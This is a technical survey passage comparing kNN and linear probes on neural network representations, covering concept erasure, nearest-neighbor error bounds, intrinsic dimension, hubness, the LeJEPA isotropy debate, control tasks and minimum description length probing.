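Concept erasure tries to remove a property, such as gender, from a representation while changing the rest as little as possible. Linear erasure methods are designed to make linear probes fail on the resulting vectors. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes iterative nullspace projection (INLP) as one of the early methods. INLP trains a linear probe for the property, projects every vector onto the directions that don't affect the probe's output, and repeats both steps with a new probe.

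*LEACE* (2023), by Belrose and colleagues, replaces the repetition with a formula:

$$r(h) = h - \Sigma^{1/2} P \, \Sigma^{-1/2} (h - \mu)$$

As in whitening, μ is the mean and Σ the covariance matrix (with a generalized inverse where needed). The formula whitens the vector, projects it with P onto the directions in which the class means differ, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. All classes then have the same mean. Among affine maps that achieve this, LEACE changes the vectors least, measured by average squared distance.

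Once the class means are equal, no linear probe can reach a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss such as cross-entropy. With a convex loss, the average loss within a class is at least the loss at that class's average score. A linear probe's average score for a class is its score at the class mean, so every class has the same average score. A constant prediction of that score would therefore do at least as well as the probe.

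This argument doesn't cover nearest-neighbor probes. In the four-cluster example, the class means are already equal, so LEACE changes no vectors and kNN still classifies every point correctly. Even for linear probes, the guarantee limits the loss rather than the accuracy, and a line can still get 75% of the four clusters right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that some linear scores can still be useful for ranking examples when the class means are equal. The class means in held-out data also differ slightly from those used to fit the formula, which can leave a small linear signal.

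A kNN probe can also miss content that remains. The 100 irrelevant coordinates that varied more for dogs than for cats have equal class means, and kNN on them classifies almost every query as a cat. But a probe that classifies a query as a dog when the squared length of these coordinates exceeds about 122 is right about 92% of the time.

Testing erasure therefore requires several kinds of nonlinear classifier. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) uses a support vector machine with an RBF kernel and a network with two hidden layers of 128 units. The support vector machine resembles a weighted kNN vote, since each stored vector h_i contributes a learned weight times exp(−γ‖h − h_i‖²), so close vectors count most. Each erasure method's score is the highest accuracy in ten runs, seven of the support vector machine with different kernel settings and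 three of the network with different random starts. These classifiers detected sensitive information in representations where earlier classifiers had failed to, mainly because the earlier ones were difficult to train.

Nonlinear erasure can remove more of a property than linear erasure. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), the accuracy of nonlinear probes fell to near-random levels in some configurations, and the property became harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions. However, removing dimensions can also remove other content.

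### A large kNN lead on medical images

Gokmen and Bumgardner (2025), in *DINO-MX*, report that kNN beat linear probes by 10–25% on two sets of medical images, BloodMNIST (blood cells) and PathMNIST (colon tissue). They tested networks trained with DINO, the self-supervised method of Caron and colleagues, and its successor, DINOv2. They attribute this to "rich, non-linear structures that linear classifiers cannot capture" in the features.

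The gaps in their own tables range much more widely, from 4 to 60 points. The largest are in networks they had not adapted to medical images. On BloodMNIST, the small DINOv2 network scored 34% with a linear probe and 94% with kNN. After full fine-tuning (further training of the whole network), the gaps on both datasets shrank to between 4 and 8 points.

The alternative explanation is that the linear probes were under-trained. Gokmen and Bumgardner report the usual number of neighbors, k = 5, but not the linear probe's optimizer, learning rate or number of passes. An independent benchmark makes this explanation look likely. In *Rethinking model prototyping through the MedMNIST+ dataset collection*, Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues (2024) ran both probes on a DINO network of the same type and size, ViT-B/16, also without adapting it. They trained the linear probe for up to 100 passes at a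 learning rate of 0.0001, and used k = 11 with cosine similarity for the nearest-neighbor probe.

| Dataset | Study | Linear probe | kNN probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BloodMNIST | Gokmen and Bumgardner | 71% | 97% |
| BloodMNIST | Doerrich and colleagues | 98.7% | 96.8% |
| PathMNIST | Gokmen and Bumgardner | 88% | 99% |
| PathMNIST | Doerrich and colleagues | 96.1% | 94.3% |

If a linear probe can reach 98.7% on these features, nonlinear structure is a poor explanation for a score of 71%. Image size is also unlikely to explain the difference. The benchmark figures are for images of 224 × 224 pixels, but the linear probe still reached 88.8% on BloodMNIST with 28 × 28 images.

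The 99% kNN accuracy on PathMNIST is also puzzling, because it is higher than any result in the benchmark for that dataset, including those of networks trained end to end on it. Different test images or a different split could explain this, so the kNN score needs checking as well.

The benchmark also includes a clear case where kNN's lead doesn't come from nonlinear structure. SAM is a network trained to outline objects in images. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays, its linear probe had an accuracy of 62.5% at all four image sizes, with no variation between runs, which is what a probe gets by giving every X-ray the same label. At the largest size, kNN reached 86.1%. Yet the linear probe's outputs ranked a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it about 90% of the time, so its weights separated the two classes well but its decision boundary was in the wrong place. Doerrich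 and colleagues used the same learning rate for every network, and it was probably a poor fit for SAM's features.

### Telling nonlinear structure from poor training

The first step is to tune the linear probe by standardizing the coordinates, choosing the learning rate and penalty on validation data, and training until the loss stops falling. If the probe then matches kNN, the original one was under-trained. If it fits the training examples almost perfectly but does badly on held-out ones, the more likely problem is too few labels.

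If the tuned linear probe can't fit even the training data well, a small multilayer probe trained on the same vectors can test for nonlinear structure. For the four clusters, one hidden layer of four ReLU units is enough (a ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise). The units can compute |x + y| − |x − y|, which is 2 for the positive clusters and −2 for the negative ones. If the multilayer probe matches kNN and the tuned linear probe does not, that is good evidence of nonlinear structure, as long as a control rules out the multilayer probe's own capacity as the reason. If the multilayer probe also falls short, it may be hard to train, as in the erasure experiments, or the kNN score may be too high because the bank contains near-copies of the test images.

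For DINO's ViT-B/16 on BloodMNIST, the benchmark's 98.7% already amounts to a tuned linear probe result, and no nonlinear explanation is needed. The small DINOv2 network, with its 60-point gap, still needs a tuned linear probe.

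## How do dimension and the number of labelled examples affect each probe?

More labelled examples help both probes, but the two approach different limits. A linear probe approaches the lowest error any flat boundary can reach, which is 25% on the four clusters of the previous section. A kNN probe can approach the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier could reach from the same vectors, as long as k grows with the number of labelled examples but more slowly. For the four clusters, the Bayes error is zero.

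A linear probe usually gets near its limit with far fewer examples than a kNN probe. Suppose the label is a number that depends linearly on a Gaussian representation with d coordinates, plus noise of variance σ². A least-squares probe fitted to N examples then adds an average squared error of σ²d/(N − d − 1) to the unavoidable σ². With d = 768 and ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs, the added error is 0.06% of the noise variance. With 10,000 examples it is 8%, and with 1,000 it is more than three times the noise variance, which is why probes on small datasets need a regularization penalty. kNN has no such simple formula, because how quickly its error falls as N grows depends on how the vectors are spread out and how the labels change between them.

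### The nearest neighbor and the Bayes error

For two classes and k = 1, Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* (1967) that as the bank grows without limit, the error of the probe converges to a value R_NN that satisfies

$$R^* \le R_{NN} \le 2R^*(1-R^*)$$

where R* is the Bayes error. If the Bayes error is 5%, the nearest-neighbor error ends up between 5% and 9.5%.

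In an unlimited bank, the nearest neighbor is at almost the same position as the query, so the two labels are independent draws with the same probabilities. Let r be the probability of the less likely label at that position. The best classifier picks the more likely label and is wrong with probability r. The nearest-neighbor probe is wrong when the two draws differ, which has probability 2r(1 − r). This is at least r because r is at most one half. Averaging over all positions gives the two sides of the bound. Cover and Hart needed some conditions on the distribution of the data, but *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) gives two proofs that don't need them.

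Using more neighbors brings the limit closer to the Bayes error. If r is 5% everywhere, the limiting error rate is 9.5% with one neighbor and 5.7% with a majority vote among three.

Solving the inequality for R* gives a lower bound on the Bayes error:

$$R^* \ge \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2R_{NN}}}{2}$$

A limiting error of 20% therefore means a Bayes error between 11.3% and 20%. This formula requires the error for an unlimited bank. The error with a real bank can be far higher, so putting it into the formula doesn't give a reliable lower limit on the Bayes error. In the 101-coordinate example, the nearest neighbor was wrong about 46% of the time with a bank of 1,000. Using that error in the formula gives a Bayes error of at least 36%, but the true Bayes error is zero. With finite data, the held-out error of either probe is safe to use only as an upper estimate of the Bayes error, apart from chance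 variation in the test set, because no classifier can beat the Bayes error.

In *Asymptotic Slowing Down of the Nearest-Neighbor Classifier* (1991), Snapp, Psaltis and Venkatesh calculated how fast the nearest-neighbor error approaches its limit as the number of labelled vectors, M, grows. For smooth enough distributions in d dimensions and large enough M, the error exceeds its limit by about a/M^(2/d), where a depends on the distribution. Halving this excess takes 2^(d/2) times as many labelled vectors, which is twice as many in two dimensions, about a thousand times as many in 20, and about 10¹⁵ times as many in 100.

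### A bound for kNN on learned features

Cover and Hart took the vectors as given. With a probe, a network f has first turned an image or a text into a vector, and it may have lost information on the way. Rimanic, Renggli and colleagues (2020), in *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations*, bounded the error of kNN in this setting, again for two classes:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{n,k}] - R^* = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\right) + O\!\left(L\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/d}\right) + O\!\left(\sqrt[4]{\mathcal{E}_g}\right)$$

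The left side is the expected error with a bank of n vectors, minus the Bayes error for the raw inputs. On the right, g is a function, such as a logistic probe, that estimates the probability of one class from the feature vector. 𝓔_g is its mean squared error against the true probability, and L is its Lipschitz constant, the most its estimate can change per unit of distance.

The 1/√k term reflects chance, since a vote among few neighbors is noisy. The middle term reflects the neighbors' distance from the query. In a bounded region of d dimensions, the k-th neighbor is typically at a distance proportional to (k/n)^(1/d), and the estimated probability can change by at most L times that distance. If L is small, the neighbors have nearly the same label probabilities as the query, even when they are not very close.

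The fourth root comes from using g in place of the true label probability. Nobody can check how fast the true probability changes across the feature space of a deep network. But if g is close to it on average, the true probability can't change much faster than g does, except for a small share of pairs of vectors. Rimanic and colleagues balanced the size of this share against the tolerated difference, and the best balance gives the fourth root. The same term covers information lost by the network. This loss can raise the Bayes error by at most 2√𝓔_g, and more labels don't reduce it.

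For a logistic probe, L is at most a quarter of the length of the weight vector, because the logistic curve's maximum slope is 1/4. The paper therefore predicts that if logistic probes fit two representations equally well, kNN should work better on the one whose probe needs smaller weights.

The comparison is only meaningful between representations of similar scale, because doubling all vectors halves the necessary weights without changing any neighbors. In the bound, the constants hidden by the O notation grow with the size of the region, which compensates for differences in scale. The 101-coordinate example illustrates the prediction. Multiplying the informative coordinate by 100 makes the necessary weight 100 times smaller, but increases the typical distance between vectors of different classes only about sevenfold, from 14 to 101. Nearest-neighbor accuracy rises from 54% to 100%.

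The bound is far too loose to predict the actual error. At k = 20, the 1/√k term is already 0.22, and a squared error of only 0.01 has a fourth root of 0.32. The bound is useful as a guide to what to measure when comparing representations.

Rimanic and colleagues tested this on three image datasets and three text datasets, using 30 feature transformations, from principal component analysis to pretrained networks. They used the single nearest neighbor by Euclidean distance.

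The number of dimensions predicted the kNN error poorly, and on some text datasets the correlation was negative. On Yelp reviews, transformations with the same number of dimensions had very different kNN errors. On images, the squared error of a logistic probe predicted the kNN error very well, and adding the size of the weights hardly improved the prediction. On text, the size of the weights mattered more. Among the better transformations with similar squared errors, smaller weights went with lower kNN errors, as predicted.

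The correlations overstate how much the weights help, because Rimanic and colleagues fitted the mix of the two measures to each dataset, and adding a measure can't worsen the correlation on the data used for fitting. The matched comparisons on text are better evidence.

### Why kNN can work in 768 dimensions

The middle term grows sharply with dimension. For k = 20 and n = 1.28 million, k/n is about 0.000016, and (k/n)^(1/d) is 0.004 when d = 2, 0.33 when d = 10 and 0.986 when d = 768.

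If the vectors fill a cube evenly, these numbers are the width of a smaller cube that holds 20 of them, as a share of the full width. The smaller cube has 0.4% of the full width in two dimensions and 98.6% in 768, where even the nearest neighbors are nearly as far away as everything else. More data would not fix this, because shrinking the smaller cube to half the full width in 768 dimensions would take about 3 × 10²³² vectors.

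Yet kNN probes work on vectors of this length. On the blood cell images of the previous section, kNN reached 96.8% with a DINO network that outputs 768 numbers. The calculation assumes the vectors fill all the dimensions, but a trained network's vectors don't.

How close the neighbors are depends on the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways the vectors vary around a given point. If the vectors lie on a smooth m-dimensional surface inside the larger space, the distance to the k-th neighbor shrinks in proportion to (k/n)^(1/m), whatever d is. For example, adding 766 zeros to each vector in a two-dimensional set leaves all the distances unchanged, so kNN works exactly as it did in two dimensions. Real vectors don't lie exactly on a surface, but variation off it does little harm as long as it adds little to the distances.

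A low intrinsic dimension doesn't help a linear probe the way it helps a kNN probe. If the vectors lie on a curve that winds through all 768 dimensions, their intrinsic dimension is one, but they still vary in every direction. A kNN probe then needs only enough labelled examples to cover the curve, while an unpenalized linear probe still has 768 weights to fit. With few labels, kNN can therefore be more accurate even when a good linear boundary exists.

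In *Minimalistic Unsupervised Representation Learning with the Sparse Manifold Transform*, Chen, Yun and colleagues (2022) found signs that small patches of handwritten digits have a low intrinsic dimension. They described each patch of 6 × 6 pixels by a short vector, scaled to length one, and combined the patch vectors into a vector for the whole image. kNN classified 99.2% of the digits correctly with 32 numbers per patch, 98.8% with four, 98.3% with three and 97.1% with two. Four numbers scaled to length one can vary in only three independent ways, so Chen and colleagues suggest that the patches lie close to a three-dimensional surface. A whole digit combines many patches and can vary in more ways.

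### The same representation with more and fewer dimensions

In the same paper, Chen and colleagues ran both probes on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, while changing only the number of dimensions they kept. Their method, which doesn't use a deep network, compares each patch of an image with 8,192 stored patches and records which are similar enough. A linear map then shortens this record so that patches from the same image end up close together.

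| Dimensions per patch | kNN probe | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 74.7% | 69.0% |
| 110 | 77.6% | 74.5% |
| 350 | 79.3% | 78.6% |
| 500 | 79.4% | 79.7% |
| 800 | 79.3% | 80.2% |
| 3,200 | 77.9% | 81.0% |
| 8,192 | 75.2% | 80.4% |

kNN leads by three points at 110 dimensions and trails by five at 8,192. Near 500 the two are level, since a gap of 0.3 points is only 30 of the 10,000 test images. Had Chen and colleagues tested only one of these sizes, they could have concluded that either probe was the better one.

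Much of kNN's decline comes from how the linear map is built. The map ranks directions by how little patches of the same image differ along them, keeps the top-ranked ones, and gives them all equal variance. The first few hundred directions therefore contain the content that patches share, which tends to be informative about the class. Later directions contain more and more detail specific to single patches, but they have the same variance, so they count equally in kNN's distances. With all 8,192 directions, the map is a whitening transform. A linear probe can give the less useful directions small weights, and it loses only 0.6 points between 3,200 and 8,192 dimensions.

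In low dimensions, the linear probe probably does worse because its flat boundaries can't separate ten classes with so few coordinates, while kNN's boundaries can curve. Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Which dimensions are kept matters more than how many. When Chen and colleagues replaced their map with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance, kNN accuracy at 500 dimensions fell from 79.4% to 59.9%. With PCA, every cut in dimensions lowered kNN accuracy from the 75.2% it reached with all of them.

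These results come from one unusual method and one dataset, so the crossing point may not be near 500 elsewhere. The dimensions are per patch, so the vector for a whole image is longer.

### Hubs

High dimension also makes some stored vectors far more influential than others. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) examines how often each point appears among the k nearest neighbors of the other points. The average count is k, but the counts become very uneven as the dimension rises, and a few points, called hubs, become neighbors of very many others. *A comprehensive empirical comparison of hubness reduction in high-dimensional spaces* (Feldbauer and Flexer, 2018) also describes antihubs, which are rarely or never nearest neighbors of other points.

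A bank of 1,000 vectors with 100 independent standard normal coordinates shows how this happens. The squared length of a vector is 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 14. A stored vector with a squared length of 72, two standard deviations below average, has a mean squared distance of 172 to a new query, compared with 200 for a vector of average length. In two dimensions, this kind of difference would hardly matter, because every query has some stored vectors very close by. In 100 dimensions no stored vectors are that close, so being slightly closer to queries on average is enough to make a vector a frequent neighbor. The short vector is among the ten nearest neighbors of about 7% of queries, compared with about 0.4% for a vector of average length and about 0.02% for one with a squared length of 128.

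The labels of antihubs are almost never used, so a nearest-neighbor probe can effectively have far fewer labelled examples than its bank contains. A wrong label on a hub can add a wrong vote to many predictions. A linear probe doesn't look up neighbors, so it has no hubs in this sense, although unusual training examples can affect its weights.

Cosine similarity removes the advantage of short vectors. But if the mean of the vectors is far from the origin, vectors that point in its direction are similar to everything and can become hubs instead. Subtracting the mean first reduces this effect. Counting how often each stored vector appears among the neighbors of held-out queries is a quick way to check for hubs.

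### Would equal variance in every direction be best?

One could train networks to produce representations whose geometry suits probes. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) conclude that the best distribution of vectors for probes, when the task is unknown during training, is the isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same variance in every direction. LeJEPA is a self-supervised method that trains a network to give different views of the same image similar vectors, while an added loss pushes the vectors toward this distribution.

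Two lemmas about linear probes fitted by least squares compare representations with the same total variance. For example, one representation might have variances of 1.9 and 0.1 along two directions, while the other has a variance of 1.0 along each.

The first lemma concerns probes with an L2 penalty, which shrinks the weight along a direction of variance v by a fraction λ/(v + λ). If λ is 0.1 on the same scale and the label depends only on the direction with variance 0.1, the probe loses 50% of the correct weight, compared with 9% in the isotropic case. Every anisotropic representation has a task on which it loses more weight than the isotropic one, because at least one direction has less than the average variance. But if the label depends only on the direction with variance 1.9, the loss is 5%, and the anisotropic representation is better.

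According to the second lemma, the weights of an unpenalized probe vary between training samples in proportion to the sum of 1/v over all directions. In the example, this sum is 10.5 for the anisotropic representation and 2 for the isotropic one. The predictions are still equally accurate in both cases, because an invertible linear map doesn't change an unpenalized probe's predictions. The weight along the low-variance direction is more uncertain, but the probe multiplies it by small numbers, and the two effects cancel.

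The theorem for kNN covers a version that averages the labels of all stored vectors within a fixed radius r of the query q. For small r, its systematic error is about

$$\frac{r^2}{d+2}\left(\nabla \eta(q)\cdot\nabla \log p(q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\eta(q)\right)$$

where η is the probability of the label and p the density of the vectors. The first part arises because more neighbors lie on the side where the density is higher. If the label probability also rises in that direction, the average comes out too high. The second part reflects the curvature of η.

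Balestriero and LeCun then treat the task as random and assume that η is equally likely to rise in any direction. The part of the mean squared error that depends on slopes is proportional to the Fisher information of p, the average squared steepness of log p. Among distributions with a given covariance matrix, the Gaussian has the lowest Fisher information, equal to the sum of 1/v over the directions. With the total variance fixed, that sum is smallest when all the variances are equal. For kernel probes, which weight every stored vector by its closeness, they derive an upper bound on the error, and the isotropic Gaussian minimizes this bound too.

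Besides an unknown task and fixed total variance, the result requires that the curvature terms not depend on the distribution, because they are as large as the term being minimized. The proof also covers only systematic error at a fixed small radius, without considering whether a real bank has any vectors within that radius. An isotropic Gaussian in 768 dimensions has the highest possible intrinsic dimension, so it is close to the worst case for finding near neighbors. The usual kNN probe, which takes the 20 nearest vectors however far away they are, can do better when the variance is concentrated in fewer directions.

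In the 101-coordinate example, kNN did better with the informative coordinate stretched than with equal variances, so the results don't imply that equal variance is best for a single known task.

### Replies from 2026

Several papers have since questioned the isotropic target. Jenkinson Alvarez (2026), in *Beyond Isotropy in JEPAs*, describes the set of possible tasks by a matrix H, with the constraint wᵀH⁻¹w ≤ 1 on the weights w. The covariance with the lowest worst-case task variance is then proportional to H⁻¹. Choosing equal variances instead raises it by a factor of

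$$\rho(H) = \frac{d\,\lambda_{\max}(H)}{\mathrm{tr}(H)}$$

which is 1 if H treats all directions alike and can approach d otherwise. With two directions and eigenvalues of 1 and 9, it is 1.8. If H is unknown, no fixed covariance is safe, because for each one there is some H that makes the factor approach d. This doesn't contradict Balestriero and LeCun, since Jenkinson Alvarez holds tr(HΣ) fixed rather than the total variance. It also concerns the variance of a task's output, and he notes that it doesn't bound prediction error.

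He also trained a network without an isotropic target. After 30 passes over CIFAR-100, it scored 4.9 points higher with kNN and 3.5 points higher with a linear probe than a network trained with LeJEPA's added loss. But the two networks also differed in how they predicted one view from another, so the gain can't be attributed to geometry alone.

*MM-LeJEPA* (2026) keeps the original theorem's reasoning but changes its assumption about tasks. If tasks link two kinds of input, the best distribution is no longer isotropic. *LocaLeJEPA* lists other proposed targets, including Gaussians confined to a subspace and uniform distributions on a sphere, and notes that they do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

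Das and Chaudhari (2026) make the most direct challenge in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, arguing that equal variance is best only in the worst case over all tasks and that natural tasks can benefit from unequal variances. They also found that LeJEPA doesn't reach its target of equal variances. The participation ratio of the variances v, (Σv)²/Σv², equals the dimension d if all the variances are equal and is lower otherwise. It was much smaller than d throughout training.

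One reason is that the added loss tests the vectors only through their projections onto random lines, and misses large departures from the target. Das and Chaudhari constructed batches of 256 vectors in 64 dimensions that occupied only 32 of those dimensions, and the test accepted 90% of the batches as isotropic. Using more lines didn't help, but larger batches did.

Das and Chaudhari's training experiments are evidence against the Gaussian rather than against equal variance. In an isotropic Gaussian, a vector's length is independent of its direction. When they trained networks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, dropping the independence requirement raised linear probe accuracy from 80.0% to 81.0%. LeJEPA's loss gave 78.9%. But the improved method still pushes the directions to be uniform, and they prove that if it succeeds, the variances are nearly equal, within 12.5% of their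 target value for the 256-dimensional vectors they used. The experiments did not test whether unequal variances would do better on these tasks.

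## Does a high score reflect the representation or the probe?

A probe can score well because the network has arranged its vectors usefully, or because the probe has enough capacity to learn almost any labels from distinct vectors. A linear probe gets this capacity from its many weights, and a kNN probe gets it from its bank of labeled vectors.

### Fitting arbitrary labels

As with cluster centers, a hyperplane in d dimensions can split up to d + 1 single examples into any two groups. Adding a 1 to the end of every vector turns the constant b into one more weight. If the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), the d + 1 longer vectors are linearly independent, so the equations w · h_i + b = y_i have a solution for any labels y_i of +1 or −1. With 1,024 examples and vectors of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can therefore reach 100% training accuracy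 whatever the labels are.

With more than d + 1 points, some labellings become impossible. The share of all labellings of N points that a flat boundary can still fit is

$$\frac{1}{2^{N-1}}\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{j}$$

which equals one half at N = 2(d + 1). For vectors of 4,096 numbers, that is 8,194 examples. If we label that many examples by coin flips, there is an even chance that a linear probe can separate them perfectly.

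A kNN probe with k = 1 can fit any labels on any number of distinct points, because each stored point is its own nearest neighbor. A larger k averages over more stored points. If the labels are coin flips and the query is one of the stored points, a majority vote matches the query's label 69% of the time with k = 5 and 59% with k = 21.

Held-out testing removes this problem if the arbitrary labels are independent from one example to the next. *To See or To Please* (2026) took 1,000 hidden vectors from each of three models that process images and text, and randomly labelled half of them 0 and half 1. A logistic probe averaged 48–49% accuracy on held-out vectors, and no layer of any model exceeded 53%. The same kind of probe distinguished real images from noise with at least 99% accuracy at its best layer.

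But held-out testing doesn't help if the arbitrary labels depend on something that training and test examples share. If every occurrence of the word "table" has the same arbitrary label, a probe that recognizes the word can label new occurrences correctly, even though the network learned nothing about the label.

### Random tags for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech, using 45 tags, from the hidden vectors of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word one random tag, drawn with the same tag frequencies as in the real data, and kept that tag for every occurrence of the word. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

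| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |

The large multilayer probes beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real tags but by more than 20 on the random ones. Their small advantage on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech nonlinearly. The linear probe also learned the random tags well enough to get 71% right, so its score on the real tags may partly reflect the probe's ability to learn rather than what ELMo encodes.

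Training on fewer sentences or penalizing large weights also made the multilayer probes more selective, while dropout, the most popular remedy at the time, mostly didn't.

Low selectivity doesn't prove that a probe's extra accuracy is spurious. Hewitt and Liang also had probes predict which other word in the sentence each word depends on. A multilayer probe scored 92.3% on this task and 93.0% on its control, so its selectivity was negative. Yet it beat the simpler probe, which scored 89.0% on the task, and Hewitt and Liang think some of the information about sentence structure may be nonlinear.

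### What would a kNN probe do with random tags?

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) points out that the best solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task has no learned weights. It looks up the tag a word had in training and guesses the most common tag for unseen words. A kNN probe, which Hewitt and Liang did not test, does the same lookup whenever a query's nearest neighbors are other occurrences of the same word.

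ELMo's input layer gives each word a single fixed vector, whatever the sentence, as *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) notes. Other occurrences of the query's word are therefore at distance zero, so the kNN probe is certain to copy their random tag. On the real tags, it can't do better than each word's most common tag, because "love" has the same vector as a noun and as a verb. Its selectivity would probably be negative. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) reports that a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones at this layer.

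For deeper layers, we have to infer the answer from how closely a word's occurrences cluster. If the nearest neighbor is the same word with probability s, and two different words share a random tag with probability c, a kNN probe with k = 1 scores about s + (1 − s)c on the control.

In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) measured something close to s in the language model Qwen3-8B. For sets of 10,000 text excerpts that each ended in a noun, they counted how many of a noun's nearest neighbors were the same noun. The share was close to 1 in the early and middle layers, so a kNN probe there would copy nearly all the random tags and have little or no selectivity.

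By the final layers, the share of neighbors that were the query's own word fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 in the sets with the most distinct nouns, where each noun occurred only a few times. This should raise selectivity, but a vote can sometimes still recover the arbitrary tag. If 6 of 20 neighbors are the query's own word and the other 14 have scattered tags, the vote returns the word's tag. Osman and colleagues did not test random tags, so the selectivity of a kNN probe remains unmeasured.

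Hidden vectors can also encode word identity in a form that raw distances don't reveal. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, matched hidden vectors of the language model BERT to input tokens by nearest-neighbor lookup. At the last layer they identified 93% of tokens, but only after fitting a linear map from hidden vectors to input vectors. Their lookup was also easier than a kNN probe's because it searched only the tokens in the same sentence, 58 on average.

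Low selectivity in a kNN probe would mean that the vectors are grouped by word, since the probe has no weights to overfit. A more useful test is whether the probe beats a plain word lookup on the real tags, especially for words such as "love" that can have more than one tag.

### Control scores also depend on the network

Hewitt and Liang argue that only the probe can learn the random tags, because nothing in training leads a network to encode them. If so, a probe's accuracy on these tags should not depend on the network. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* by replacing all the weights of the language model GPT-2 with random ones.

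| Method | Trained, real tags | Trained, random tags | Untrained, real tags | Untrained, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |

Accuracy on the random tags fell for every method, so that accuracy depends on the vectors as well as the probe. The prompting method, which trains a prefix of 200 artificial tokens to make GPT-2 output the tag, is the least selective of the three on the trained network. But on the untrained network, it learned almost nothing beyond predicting the most common tag, which would score 12.6%. Prompting therefore has the greatest ability to learn the task by itself if judged by selectivity, but the least if judged by its results on the untrained network.

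Selectivity is still useful for comparing two probes on the same vectors, but it is harder to interpret when the vectors differ. For example, the linear probe's accuracy on real tags was 0.6 points lower on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help the probe predict both real and random tags.

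Pimentel and colleagues also object that memorizing words is part of knowing a language, so choosing probes for high selectivity penalizes a useful ability. They see probing as a way to estimate mutual information, so they recommend using the most accurate probe available.

Belinkov notes that randomly tagging words is a suitable control for probes of word properties, but that it is less clear what control to use for properties of whole sentences. One option is to identify groups of examples that a probe could recognize and give each group a random label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this with positions in a chain of reasoning. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden vector into another run of a language model leads to a correct answer, which happens more often with vectors from early positions. One control gives every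 vector at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 main probes beat this second control, so they had learned more than the differences between positions.

A control task needs to assign random labels by group, so that all examples in a group share a label. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a control task simply as random labels for inputs. If each example gets its own random label, any probe should score at chance on held-out data, and selectivity is just accuracy minus chance.

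A control can also show that a task is too easy. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether multilayer probes could decode the colors of objects from six language models. The right answer was among the probes' top ten guesses at least 82% of the time, but control probes did as well or better on all six models. The task had only about eight colors, so a probe could do well just by learning which answers were possible.

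### Counting the bits needed to learn the labels

A probe can reach similar accuracy on real and random tags but need far more examples to learn the random ones. Minimum description length (MDL) probing, which Voita and Titov introduced, accounts for this. In MDL probing, a sender who has the representations and their labels must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the representations. If both have the same probe, and it gives the correct label a probability p, transmitting that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 0.15 bits for p = 0.9.

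The two can build up a shared probe as they go. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels at the full price of log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of classes. Both sides train the same probe on these labels and use its probabilities to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the last label. With blocks ending at t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total cost is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid h_j)$$

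where θ_i is the probe trained on the first t_i examples. Voita and Titov started with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the amount each time. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code. This online code is closely related to the area under a learning curve, a plot of accuracy against the number of training examples.

With two hidden layers of 1,000 units and the same 45 tags, they found:

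| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbit | 302 kbit |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbit | 515 kbit |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbit | 717 kbit |

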